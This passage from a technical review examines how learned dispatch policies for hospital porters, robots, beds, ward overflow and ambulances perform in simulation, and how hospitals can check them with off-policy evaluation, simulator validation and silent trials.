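| 2 | 6.98% | 4.62% | 56 |
| 4 | 7.42% | 5.44% | 100 |

With two robots, the share of late urgent requests rose by 0.82 percentage points (95% interval for random variation between runs, 0.70 to 0.95). A simpler rule without the extra conditions for non-urgent jobs raised the share by 0.60 points.

The assumed handling times explain why extra robots could make the service worse. On an average route, a porter spends 7.8 minutes carrying a specimen and 1.8 minutes loading it and handing it over, or 9.6 minutes in total. If a robot goes instead, porters still spend 1.8 minutes on handling, plus about 2.1 on coordination, 2 on helping with cleaning afterwards, and an average of 0.2 on rescuing failed robots. The robot trip therefore takes 6.1 minutes of porter time and frees only 3.5.

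Those 6.1 minutes are also spread over several short tasks at different times and places. In the two-robot case, a robot waited an average of 1.9 minutes each time it needed a porter, which delayed its job. A two-minute support task in the middle of a 20-minute gap leaves the porter with two nine-minute gaps, which may be too short for other work.

An earlier version of the model had favoured robots. It added up the time for coordination and recovery but did not put these tasks in the porters' schedules, so a robot never had to wait for a busy porter. Siwek and Świetlicka attribute the reversal to scheduling these tasks, but they also changed the roster, which may explain part of it.

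### Walking and lifts matter more than the dispatch rule

The first model has a serious omission of its own, because it leaves out the porter's travel to the pickup point. The researchers corrected this in an updated model, which tracks where porters and robots are and sends the nearest available porter to the next job in the queue. They also tested two much larger rosters, one of 125 porters over three shifts and one of 62.

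With two lifts, no robots and the larger roster, 5% of requests were late or incomplete when the model left out the walk to the pickup. When the model included the walk, the share rose to 55%, mostly because the average wait for a lift rose from 4 to 37 minutes. With four lifts, the share fell to 3.2%. In the two-lift case with the walk included, porters spent only 32% of their shifts on jobs and the walks to them, so adding porters would have been the wrong remedy. The smaller roster had shorter lift waits, averaging 24.5 minutes, because fewer porters set off at the same time.

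The choice of dispatch rule had much less effect. Across 24 combinations of staffing, lift capacity, deadlines and types of goods, adding two robots under the main rule changed the share of late or incomplete requests by between −0.16 and +1.36 percentage points. A second rule, which compares estimated robot and porter times, changed it by between −0.09 and +0.56 points. Neither rule gave a consistent improvement. In one four-lift case with the smaller roster, the main rule assigned only 2.5% of requests to robots, yet the share of late requests rose from 5.9% to 7.2%.

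The updated model is more complete, but Siwek and Świetlicka stress that it does not predict lateness at Freiburg. The record lacks staffing, priorities and deadlines, so they had to assume these, along with the lift capacity and support times. In most of the results above, 84% of the requests are specimens, a share based on counts of laboratory events rather than journeys. With four lifts and the larger roster, extending the specimen deadline from 25 to 60 minutes reduced lateness from 3.2% to 0.16%. The results are therefore better evidence about which parts of a simulator matter than about whether robots help a particular hospital.

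### What a policy would learn from a simpler simulator

Suppose someone trains a dispatch policy in a simulator that leaves out the porter's part in robot deliveries. Using the times above, ten robot trips in an hour appear to free 96 minutes of porter time but actually free about 35. The difference is about an hour, so the policy will assign jobs as if one more porter were on duty.

This error changes decisions because it makes sending a robot look too good compared with sending a porter. The error is largest when the hospital is busy, because free porter time appears most valuable then. The policy will therefore learn to rely on robots most when porters are least able to load them. This would be a form of reward hacking caused by a constraint missing from the simulator. Correcting the reward would not help, because the simulated waits really are shorter.

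Leaving out lift queues causes a similar problem. If lifts are always available, starting a trip immediately never delays other trips, so the policy is not rewarded for spreading trips out. In the updated Freiburg simulation, sending out more porters at once lengthened the lift queue. A policy trained with a realistic queue might learn to hold back a routine job for a few minutes, which a policy trained without one could not learn from experience.

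More training in the same simulator would only fit the policy more closely to the wrong conditions. Testing it there would not reveal the mistake, because the test would leave out the same work as the training. The hand-written rule in the Freiburg study has a similar problem. Before it sends a robot, it checks whether the estimated trip will meet the deadline, but the estimate omits coordination, recovery from failures and waits for porters. A job estimated to finish five minutes before its deadline will be late if these add six minutes.

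A better simulator would put loading, receiving and cleaning in the same queue as the porters' other jobs, include the walk to each of these tasks, and model the lifts with their passenger traffic. In the first Freiburg model, adding six passenger lift requests an hour raised lateness without robots from 6.5% to 14.8%. If a hospital does not know its lift capacity, the designers can compare the learned policy with the baseline rule over a range of values, though this is separate from checking the simulator against real operations.

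Learning may also be useful for a smaller job than dispatch. Siwek and Świetlicka suggest that a future controller could use operational records to estimate how much longer robot trips take than the simple formula predicts. A written rule could then use this estimate to check whether a robot will arrive in time. The hospital would need one record for each physical journey, showing what was moved, how urgent it was, when it was ready, who or what took it, and every point where staff helped.

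The Boston and Freiburg simulations model robots carrying medicine and small goods, not patients. They therefore omit pickups that are slow because a patient is not ready, equipment is missing or the job needs a second porter. The gains and losses they report give little indication of how a learned policy would perform in patient transport.

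## Simulation studies of learned policies for beds, emergency patients and ambulances

Bed managers, diagnostic laboratories and ambulance controllers face much the same problem as a porter dispatcher, because each choice limits what is available for the next request. Researchers have compared learned policies with written rules more thoroughly for these decisions than for porters. A large gain over a written rule means little if the rule was poor or the gain disappears when demand changes.

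### An echo laboratory with a good simple rule

Sun and colleagues simulated a children's heart-ultrasound laboratory with seven rooms, six sonographers and 38 appointments a day. Only one room and four of the sonographers can handle fetal exams. Every minute, the program takes zero, one or two patients from each of six groups (fetal or not, and early, on time or late). This gives $3^6 = 729$ possible actions before a mask removes the infeasible ones.

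A double Q-network trained for 30,000 simulated days. Its daily penalty fell quickly for the first 1,000 to 2,000 days and then levelled off, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped.

The strongest written rule serves on-time patients first, then late ones, then early ones, whenever a suitable room and sonographer are free. Over 365 simulated days, with the same arrivals and staff absences for every policy, the learned policy only matched this rule's average waits. The learned policy also ran past closing time, which may be due to its discount factor of 0.99 per one-minute step. At 10 a.m., a penalty due at 5 p.m. counts for only $0.99^{420}$, or about 1.5%, of its size, so training gave almost no weight to evening overruns in morning decisions.

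Changing the written rule helped more than using a learned policy. The laboratory's current practice is close to booking every room and sonographer in advance for particular patients. In the simulation, every rule with such bookings led to longer average waits than serving patients as they arrived. The laboratory could switch to serving patients as they arrive without machine learning, although nobody has checked the simulated waits against real ones.

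The tests under changed conditions vary in difficulty. Sun and colleagues raised the no-show rate from 10% to 40% without retraining the policy, but this made the day easier because fewer patients came. Lengthening the average exam from about 51 minutes to more than 60 was a harder test, and waits rose by similar amounts under the learned policy and the rule.

With only four rooms and three sonographers, the learned policy did worse than the two best rules. Sun and colleagues describe this as a test without retraining, but they also show a separate learning curve for it, so it is unclear whether the original policy failed to transfer or a new one failed to learn. All the results come from a single training run, and another run might have produced a better or worse policy.

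### Requesting beds before patients are admitted

In most emergency departments, staff request an inpatient bed only after a doctor has decided to admit the patient. The patient then waits in the emergency department while the hospital finds and prepares the bed. This wait, called boarding, often lasts hours. Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, tested policies that request beds earlier. Every hour, the policy chooses how many beds to request for the department as a whole. Requesting too few makes patients board longer, while requesting too many leaves prepared beds empty.

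The simulation uses 2019 records from a large emergency department in North Carolina. One of the written rules, the greedy rule, adds up the admission probabilities of everyone in the department and subtracts the beds already requested. For example, 20 patients with a 57.7% chance of admission and 20 with an 8.5% chance give about 13 expected admissions. If the hospital is already preparing nine beds, the rule requests four more. It doesn't account for when the patients will need the beds.

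The newsvendor rule does consider timing. It is named after a newspaper seller who must buy copies before knowing how many customers will come. In its simplest form, it requests enough beds to make the probability of covering the need over a chosen period equal to

$$\frac{c_b}{c_b+c_e},$$

where $c_b$ is the cost of a boarding patient and $c_e$ the cost of an idle bed. If boarding costs four times as much, the target is 80%. Cheng and colleagues looked eight hours ahead and added a penalty on the square of the number requested, which discourages large batches. The rule assumes that no new patients will arrive and that there will be no later chance to request beds. Both assumptions are false, but they make the calculation easy.

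Cheng and colleagues trained a double Q-network, with penalties for boarding, idle beds and large requests, in a simple, fast simulator and tested the learned policy in a much more detailed one. For the test, they replaced the network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the current state, fitted to 1.2 million of the network's decisions. The results therefore apply to the tree, which may not copy the network perfectly. A hospital could read the tree but not the network.

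The table gives averages in minutes. The last row covers the newsvendor rule, the learned policy and a third policy that approximates the Markov decision process, each with several cost settings.

| Policy | Boarding time | Stay in the emergency department, all patients | Idle time of a prepared bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 248 | 407 | 0 |
| Greedy rule | 96 | 349 | 35 |
| A bed for every patient | 77 | 342 | 357 |
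| Three adjustable policies | 77–179 | 342–381 | 1–95 |

The greedy rule shortens the average stay by 58 minutes, and no policy shortens it by more than about 65. So most of the benefit comes from requesting beds early, which a one-line formula can do.

Among the adjustable policies, the newsvendor rule generally gave the best trade-off between boarding and idle beds, although the differences were not always statistically significant. For similar boarding times, the learned policy's requests varied least from hour to hour, which is an advantage because a sudden batch of requests can delay the staff who prepare beds. Such a batch would probably also lead to a batch of patient transfers for the porters.

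Cheng and colleagues then ran the same policies, without retraining, through a simulated influenza surge. Arrivals in two of the five triage levels grew by 1.5% a day for three weeks, peaked at 37% above normal, and fell back over the next three weeks. The hospital increased its beds from 337 to 400 five days after the surge began, which made the test somewhat easier.

All three adjustable policies still did much better than current practice, and the greedy rule remained competitive. The newsvendor rule kept the best trade-off between boarding and idle beds, though its advantage in total length of stay was less clear. Cheng and colleagues did not compare how much requests varied during the surge, so the results do not show whether the learned policy kept its one clear advantage.

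### Placing patients in other wards

When a ward is full, its new patients can wait for a bed or "overflow" to a ward that normally treats another specialty. Overflow shortens the wait but can make care worse, and it takes a bed that the other ward may soon need. Sun, Dai and Shi trained their policy to make this choice eight times a day. Their basic simulator uses patient-flow statistics from a large teaching hospital in Asia and has five wards, 315 beds and 70 arrivals a day.

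Each waiting patient adds a penalty of 6 points per three-hour period. In the main five-ward setting, an overflow adds 30 points if the patient goes to the preferred alternative ward and 35 otherwise, so one overflow is penalized at least as much as 15 hours of waiting. Earlier studies suggest roughly 6 to 10 hours, but Sun, Dai and Shi argue that extra coordination and knock-on effects may justify a higher penalty.

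The main difficulty is the number of possible assignments. If $q_j$ patients of specialty $j$ are waiting and $w_j$ suitable wards have enough free beds, the number of ways to place everyone is

$$\prod_j \binom{q_j+w_j}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a hospital has 20 wards and three are full, with 5, 3 and 2 patients waiting for them. If each of the ten patients could go to any of the other 17 wards, there would be $26{,}334\times1{,}140\times171$ possible assignments, or about 5 billion, which is too many for a network to have a separate output for each.

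### Splitting a joint assignment into single decisions

The solution is to place one patient at a time:

1. The program puts the waiting patients in order, for example by arrival time.
2. For the first patient, the network takes the number of patients in each ward, the discharges expected that day and the time of day. It returns a probability for each ward and for waiting. A mask removes wards that are full or unsuitable.
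3. The program draws one option from these probabilities and updates the ward counts as if the patient had already moved.
4. It repeats this for the next patient with the new counts. When every patient has a decision, the hospital carries out the whole set.

Each of the ten patients in the example has at most 18 options, so the network outputs at most 180 probabilities, compared with 5 billion for the joint choice. The Boston robot dispatcher uses a similar shortcut, planning for one robot at a time.

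The probability of a joint assignment is the product of the probabilities of its individual assignments. Suppose a medical patient and a surgical patient are waiting, and wards C and D have one free bed each. The network gives the medical patient a 60% chance of going to C. Once C is full, it gives the surgical patient a 50% chance of going to D. The probability of both placements is $0.6\times0.5=0.30$.

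Deciding for one patient at a time could easily make the policy myopic. Training avoids this by scoring the whole set of placements together. It estimates the advantage $A$, which is the cost of the set, including its effect on later costs, minus the expected cost from the same state under the current policy. A negative $A$ means the set had a lower cost than expected, so training makes every placement in it more likely.

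Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can go. Let $r$ be the new probability of the joint assignment divided by the old one. Training minimises the average of

$$\max\{\,rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\,\},$$

where the clip function replaces any $r$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. If the two probabilities in the example rise to 0.7 and 0.6, their product is 0.42 and $r=1.4$. With $A=-10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the expression is −14. At $r=1.5$ it reaches −15, and raising $r$ further brings no more benefit.

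These small updates were essential. Sun, Dai and Shi also tried a method that placed patients one at a time but always chose the option with the lowest estimated cost. In the five-ward hospital, the best version of this method had an average cost of 259, compared with 240 for the rule that represents current practice. Its results also varied widely between training rounds, because a small error in the estimates could change which option it chose.

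When the assignment is split, the order of patients can affect the average cost. The order had little effect in the basic hospital, but with five fewer beds, the average cost was 248 when the order was random and 232 when patients from the busiest specialties went first. A hospital using this method would have to choose the order with some care.

### How much the overflow policy gained

In the five-ward hospital, the learned policy's average cost was between 202 and 209, depending on the version. The average cost was 240 under current practice, which allows overflow only between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. Sun, Dai and Shi also tuned a rule that starts to overflow patients when a specialty's queue passes a threshold, with separate thresholds for day and night. The best thresholds gave an average cost of 233, so the learned policy's average cost was 10–13% lower.

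Policies from an older method, approximate dynamic programming, had costs up to about 4% lower than PPO's. But the method needs more than ten hours for each training round, compared with two for PPO, and becomes impractical beyond five wards.

Learning seems to help more in larger hospitals. With five wards, the learned policy reduced costs by 13–16% compared with the current-practice rule. Against the same rule, it reduced costs by 23% with ten wards, from 390 to 300, and by 20% with 20 wards, from 1,250 to 1,000 (the study reports about 25%, which its own figures don't support). However, the comparison for the larger hospitals does not include a tuned threshold rule, which might have narrowed the gap.

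At the same peak queue length, the learned policy in the ten-ward hospital sent about four fewer patients a day to other wards. Alternatively, at the same overflow rate, it cut the peak share of patients waiting more than four hours by 15 percentage points.

Part of the gain comes from information that the threshold rule does not use. The learned policy holds patients back during the day, when discharges are expected, and moves more of them in the evening. It also takes neighbouring wards into account. When ward 1 is crowded, it moves more patients out of ward 2, because ward 1's patients often overflow into ward 2. A more elaborate written rule could use the same information, and comparing the policy with such a rule would show how much of the gain requires learning.

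The gain also depends on expert design. In the ten-ward hospital, Sun, Dai and Shi tried three network layouts that differed in how they handled the time of day. With otherwise similar settings, average costs ranged from 313 (20% below current practice) to 345 (12% below). Each training round in the standard set-up used 100,000 simulated days, or about 270 years of hospital operation, so the policy can learn only in a simulator.

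Sun, Dai and Shi leave sudden surges in demand to future work. The gain they report, the largest in these studies, therefore has the least evidence that it would hold if conditions changed.

### Sending an ambulance that is not the nearest

Ambulance dispatch is more like porter dispatch because the crews move around. Suppose ambulance A is in a busy city centre and ambulance B is in a quiet suburb. A call comes from a place between them, 5 minutes from A and 7 from B. While the chosen crew is away, there is a 50% chance of a call from the centre and a 10% chance of one from the suburb. The local ambulance would take 4 minutes to reach either call, and the other would take 15.

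Sending A gives an expected total response time of $5+0.5\times15+0.1\times4=12.9$ minutes, and sending B gives $7+0.5\times4+0.1\times15=10.5$ minutes. Sending B is better on average, but the person who has already called waits two minutes longer for the sake of someone who may never call. Whether a controller may do this is partly an ethical and legal question.

Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to make such choices. The program learned the value of each post-decision state (the state of the fleet just after a dispatch), which greatly reduces the number of states to learn. In their simulations, the learned policy did better than a myopic one, but this is an early result against a weak baseline. In the example, a written rule that kept one ambulance in the centre would also have chosen B.

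### Where learning helped, and how porters differ

The table compares the hospital studies by the strongest written rule in each.

| Decision | Strongest written rule | Learned policy compared with it | Same policy under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo rooms and staff | On-time, then late, then early patients | Similar waits, more penalties after closing | Similar to the rule with longer exams or more no-shows |
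| Early bed requests | Newsvendor rule | Generally a worse trade-off between boarding and idle beds, but smoother requests | Newsvendor rule still best on that trade-off in a surge |
| Overflow, 5 wards | Tuned queue thresholds | 10–13% lower cost | No surge test |
| Overflow, 10 and 20 wards | Current practice | 20–23% lower cost | No surge test |

None of these studies shows a learned policy beating a strong rule on waiting times and keeping that advantage when conditions change. The clearest gains are in ward overflow, where a patient stays for about four days and a placement in one ward affects several others. In the echo laboratory, a simple rule did as well as the learned policy because using a free room for a waiting patient is nearly always right. For bed requests, adding up admission probabilities gives a policy most of the information it needs about the future.

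Porter dispatch shares some features with both. A porter is usually free again within half an hour, so a poor assignment does not affect the service for days, and planning ahead probably helps less than it does with beds. But porters change position with every job and wards do not, so the overflow results don't show how well a policy would learn to handle these changes.

Placing one patient at a time could be adapted for assigning porters. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten jobs with ten porters, but a program that assigns the jobs in turn considers only 55 options. Sun, Dai and Shi saved about half their computing time by using the same ward counts for every patient in a batch, which worked because beds in a ward are interchangeable. A program that took this shortcut with porters would tend to choose the same well-placed porter for several jobs, because porters in different places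 are not interchangeable. A program for porters would need to update their positions and availability after each assignment.

Staff also have much more time to check an overflow decision than a porter job. Sun, Dai and Shi expect managers and nurses to use the policy's probabilities as a guide when deciding which individual patients to move. These staff have up to three hours between decisions, while a porter dispatcher in a busy hospital may have less than 90 seconds per job.

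## Testing a policy on records and in silent trials

Before a policy assigns any real jobs, a hospital can estimate from past records how well the policy would have done, check whether the simulator reproduces the hospital's own waits, and run the policy on live data while people keep making the decisions. These tests put no patient at risk, but all the hospital data they use come from times when someone else was dispatching.

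### Estimating results from past records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have done. The most common method, importance sampling, gives a past decision more weight if the new policy would make it more often than the old one did.

This table uses the 400 decisions from the SPIBB example, in which human dispatchers faced the same situation and chose among three actions. The waits are invented and cover all jobs in the half hour after each decision.

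| Dispatcher's choice | Records | Mean wait afterwards | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest porter | 280 | 12 min | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Second-nearest porter | 100 | 9 min | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Hold the job | 20 | 15 min | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is the new probability divided by the old one. Multiplying each recorded wait by its weight and averaging over all 400 records gives an estimated average wait of 10.2 minutes under the new policy, compared with 11.4 under the dispatchers.

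Since a policy makes many decisions in a row, the method multiplies the weights along each recorded sequence. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the estimator for $N$ sequences as

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n G_n, \qquad w_n=\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})},$$

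where $G_n$ is the return of sequence $n$, and $s_{n,t}$ and $a_{n,t}$ are its state and action at decision $t$. With enough records the estimate comes out right, on two conditions. The old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one would take, and the recorded state must include every reason for the old choices that also affected the outcome.

The number of records needed grows very quickly with sequence length. A sample with unequal weights is worth about $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ equally weighted records, which is one measure of the effective sample size. By this measure, the 400 decisions above are worth about 240. If each sequence contained 20 independent decisions of this kind, 28,000 recorded sequences would be worth about one equally weighted sequence.

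Gottesman and colleagues had this problem with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They trained a policy to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours and tested it on records of 3,855 intensive-care patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

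Porter dispatch is easier to evaluate than sepsis treatment in one respect, because the results of a dispatch decision start to appear within minutes, while a patient's survival is known only at the end. Some versions of the estimator use these early results by weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it. But all jobs share the same porters, so a hospital has one long history instead of thousands of separate ones. An analyst who cuts it into short sequences gets more usable data but misses any delay that an earlier decision causes after the cut.

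### Records made by a fixed rule

If the old software always sent the nearest porter, its records contain no data on other choices for importance sampling to use, just as they contained none for SPIBB. The weight for any other choice would require dividing by zero, and adding more records from the same software would not help.

If a new policy agrees with the old rule on 90% of decisions, and the disagreements occur independently, the two agree throughout a sequence of 20 decisions with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. At 1,000 jobs a day, 20 decisions take less than half an hour. At the Freiburg rate of about 120 requests per eight-hour shift, the hospital would wait nearly 300 years on average for one fully matching shift. Matching sequences also contain no evidence about the 10% of decisions on which the policies differ, because both policies made the same choices throughout them.

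Matching sequences also come mostly from quiet periods. An hour with 10 decisions matches 35% of the time, and an hour with 40 decisions only 1.5% of the time, so the average wait in matching hours is likely to look good for any policy. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar bias in the sepsis data. One of their estimators ranked never giving either treatment above all other policies, because it kept only the patients who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with.

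They recommend evaluating only actions that people have taken often enough, and policies that stay close to current practice. A hospital can also make its future records more useful. If two porters would reach a job within a minute of each other, the software could pick one at random and store the probability it used. This delays a pickup by less than a minute and provides real comparisons between near-equal choices, but not between bolder ones, such as keeping a porter in reserve for ten minutes.

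### Reasons that nobody recorded

Human dispatchers vary their choices more than fixed software does, but often for reasons missing from the records. Suppose half of all patients are ready when the dispatcher picks a porter. They wait 5 minutes for the near porter or 8 for the far one. The other half need another 20 minutes to get ready, so they wait 20 minutes whichever porter comes. The dispatcher finds out by telephone who is ready and sends the near porter to 90% of the ready patients and 10% of the others, but doesn't record who was ready.

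In the records, patients wait an average of 6.5 minutes for the near porter and 18.8 for the far one. Importance sampling therefore predicts a mean wait of 6.5 minutes for a policy that always sends the near porter, about half the dispatcher's 12.65. The policy's true mean wait is 12.5 minutes, nine seconds shorter than the dispatcher's. More records of the same kind would make the wrong prediction more precise without correcting it. Adding a "patient ready" box to the records would remove the error.

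Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical check can confirm that the records contain all such reasons, so somebody who knows the work has to judge. For porters, that probably means sitting beside the dispatchers for several shifts and noting what they learn by telephone. Zhao adds that a recorded action may be what was ordered rather than what was done. If porters swap jobs among themselves, the wait is recorded under the wrong assignment.

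### Adding a model of outcomes

A model-based estimate avoids the weights. The analyst fits a model that predicts the result of each action, then averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. These estimates vary less from sample to sample, but any error in the model affects them directly.

A doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses the weights to correct it. For single decisions, it is

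$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\hat v(s_n)+w_n\big(r_n-\hat q(s_n,a_n)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_n$ is the recorded result, $\hat q$ is the model's prediction for the recorded action, and $\hat v$ is its average prediction under the new policy. In the 400-decision example, suppose the model predicts 12 minutes for the nearest porter, which is correct, and 7 for the second nearest, which is too low. Its estimate for the new policy is then 9 minutes. The 100 waits for the second-nearest porter were 2 minutes longer than predicted and have a weight of 2.4, so correcting for them adds 1.2 minutes and brings the estimate back to 10.2. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are right.

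With little data, the correction is weak. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, discounted over the stay. The doctors' treatment was worth about 30. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, although a policy under which nobody died would have scored only 50. A doubly robust estimate also favored the learned policy over the doctors' treatment, but it included some of the model's overestimate. With an estimator that used no model, the advantage could not be distinguished from noise.

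Neither method solves the problem of unrecorded reasons. In the telephone call example, importance sampling, a model fitted to the records and the doubly robust combination would all predict 6.5 minutes.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) turned these findings into three questions for readers of a study: did the program have every variable that influenced the decisions, how many histories effectively counted, and will the policy behave as intended in future? They concluded that learning from records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

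In a 2026 review, Zhao recommends that researchers use at least two families of estimators where they can, and report confidence intervals, the effective sample size, how far the new policy departs from the old one, and the share of the new policy's decisions that have little support in the records. They should test on records that weren't used to tune the policy, preferably from a later period or another hospital, because a random split puts the same weeks into both the training and the test data. Zhao also recommends reporting any disagreement between the estimators as a result. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimators may share a false assumption.

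For porter dispatch, off-policy evaluation is most useful for comparing similar policies or for finding out that the records are inadequate for a comparison.

### Checking the simulator against the hospital

A simulator can show what would have happened under an assignment that nobody made, as long as it behaves like the hospital. To test whether it does, the designers build it from records up to a cutoff, such as the end of June, and then leave it unchanged. They run it on the actual requests and rosters from July to September, using the hospital's dispatch method from that period, and compare the simulated waits with the recorded ones. If people were dispatching, the simulator also needs a model of how they chose, and the comparison tests that model too.

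Simulated waits should match recorded waits by hour, by ward and by priority, for the slowest jobs as well as the average. The overall mean can be correct even when the simulator is wrong, because waits that are too short at night can cancel out waits that are too long in the morning. Checking every combination is impractical. With 24 hours, 20 wards and 3 priorities there are 1,440 groups, and a month of data at 360 requests a day gives each group only seven or eight requests on average. Checking hours, wards and priorities separately leaves 47 groups. Even with a perfect simulator, two or three of these would fall outside the 95% range by chance.

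Siwek and Świetlicka could not test the Freiburg simulation this way, because the record has no completion times to compare with. They kept each request's time of day, origin and destination, but they drew the recorded days in random order, which removes weekday patterns, seasons and any link between one day and the next. They also assigned urgency without regard to route or time of day, so a comparison by priority would mean little. They disclose all this in a report organised around STRESS, a framework for reporting simulation studies. A hospital can therefore see which inputs they measured and which they assumed, though the assumptions may still be wrong.

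### Reproducing a change that has already happened

A simulator can match ordinary months for the wrong reason. In the one-porter case, jobs take 10 minutes, utilisation is 0.8 and the mean wait is 40 minutes. Suppose a simulator leaves out a 2-minute walk to each pickup. Its jobs take 8 minutes and its mean wait is 14 minutes, so the designers add a constant 26 minutes to match the hospital's average. When requests increase by 15%, the real mean wait rises to 115 minutes but the simulated one only to 48.

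The designers can find such an error by simulating a change the hospital has already been through, such as a staffing cut, a lift closure or the opening of a clinic. They enter only the change itself, for example the smaller roster. If they tune the simulator to fit the period after the change, they need a different change to test it on.

Past changes usually bring other changes with them, though. After a staffing cut, nurses may start moving patients themselves, which lowers the number of requests. A simulator that replays the recorded requests includes the effect of this response without modelling its cause, and one that generates its own requests will leave it out. Zhao notes that even detailed operational simulators may omit how an organisation responds.

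The records also come from situations the old method created. A learned policy might keep porters near the emergency department and send them to wards the old method served from elsewhere. Zhao therefore recommends checking a simulator's predictions along the paths the new policy would take. The designers can run the policy in the simulator, list the journeys it relies on most, and look for them in the records. If a journey is missing, someone can walk it and time it.

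Some inputs will still be unmeasured. In the Freiburg simulation, the assumed number of lifts affected lateness much more than the dispatch rule did. A hospital can try many combinations of plausible values for these inputs, discard those that fail to reproduce its recorded waits, and compare the learned policy with the baseline rule under each remaining combination. If the learned policy does better under all of them, the missing measurements matter little. If it does better only when lifts are plentiful, the hospital should measure lift waits before going further.

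The simulator has to be more accurate when the gain it is supposed to confirm is smaller. A simulator that is wrong by three minutes for both policies may still rank them correctly, but when the predicted gain is only a few seconds per job, as in the Boston study, a small error that favours one policy could reverse the result.

### Running the policy silently

In a silent trial, the policy receives live data and makes proposals that the dispatchers never see. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for it. They describe the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in bringing artificial intelligence into care.

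*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a program that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On test data set aside from the original records, the program had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. When it ran silently on new patients between August and December 2020, its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

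The new patients were younger, and the obstructions were on a different side more often, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis brought the AUROC back to 0.85. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the program and ran a second silent trial, in which its AUROC reached 0.91.

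A dispatch program could fail for equally ordinary reasons. The live feed might send porter locations two minutes late, or the training records might contain corrected ward codes that staff enter only at the end of a shift. A test on old records would not reveal either problem.

Reviews have found silent trials useful but not standardised. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies of how medical AI performs or is overseen after development. Many were in radiology, and only a few involved silent operation. They also cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found inconsistent terms and reporting and no formal guidance. A hospital that wants to test a dispatch policy silently will therefore have to write much of the protocol itself.

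### What to log and how long to run

For each decision, the log should hold enough for somebody to reconstruct it later.

| Entry | Problems it can expose |
|---|---|
| Everything the policy received, with the time each item arrived | Missing inputs, old porter locations, unfamiliar ward codes |
| Time until the policy responded | Proposals that arrive after the dispatcher has had to act |
| The policy's first choice and its choice after the mask | Forbidden proposals, heavy reliance on the mask, faults in the mask |
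| What the dispatcher did | Disagreements to review |
| Crashes, restarts and software versions | Failures that a summary of completed decisions would hide |

Evaluators should break down missing inputs and slow responses by hour, because both may be worst when the hospital is busy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review from another field of medicine, recommends counting how often a program receives cases its training data do not support. For a dispatch policy, these would include queues longer than any in training.

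The rate of agreement with human dispatchers is a poor measure of a policy, because one that copied them perfectly would agree every time and improve nothing. It is better to have an experienced dispatcher review a sample of disagreements the next day, without being told which choice was the policy's. The reviewer may find that the policy ignored a locked corridor, or that its choice was plainly better than the dispatcher's.

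Comparing the waits after agreements with those after disagreements can also mislead, because agreement may be more common when the hospital is quiet. Gottesman and colleagues examined a similar comparison in the sepsis data. Patients did best when their doses were close to the learned policy's, but the pattern looked much the same for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment.

A silent trial needs to run long enough to include nights, weekends, a change of staff and preferably a winter surge. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a program that silently predicted length of stay at a children's hospital for six months and 1,052 admissions, with results summarised every month. A dispatcher would process that many jobs in one to three days, depending on the hospital, so a dispatch trial would collect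 enough decisions long before it had covered those conditions. Decisions made on the same busy afternoon also do not count as independent evidence.

Detecting rare faults also takes a long trial. If a fault occurs at random at a steady rate and $T$ days pass without one, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/T$ per day. After a month without a forbidden proposal, the policy could still make one every ten days on average. After six months, the limit is about one every two months. Changing the policy restarts the count, so the hospital should test the version it intends to use.

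### The consequences that a silent trial cannot show

Kwong and colleagues could check each prediction because the kidney was either obstructed or not, whatever the program predicted. A dispatch proposal has no such answer to check it against. When the policy proposes porter A and the dispatcher sends porter B, the next queue results from sending B, so the policy's next proposal responds to a queue that its own proposal did not produce.

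Adding up apparent savings is therefore misleading. For example, at 9:00 the policy proposes sending porter A to a patient, which would save 5 minutes, but the dispatcher sends someone else. At 9:03 A is still free, so the policy proposes A for a different job and appears to save another 5 minutes. The logged savings add up to 10 minutes, although A could not have done both jobs at once.

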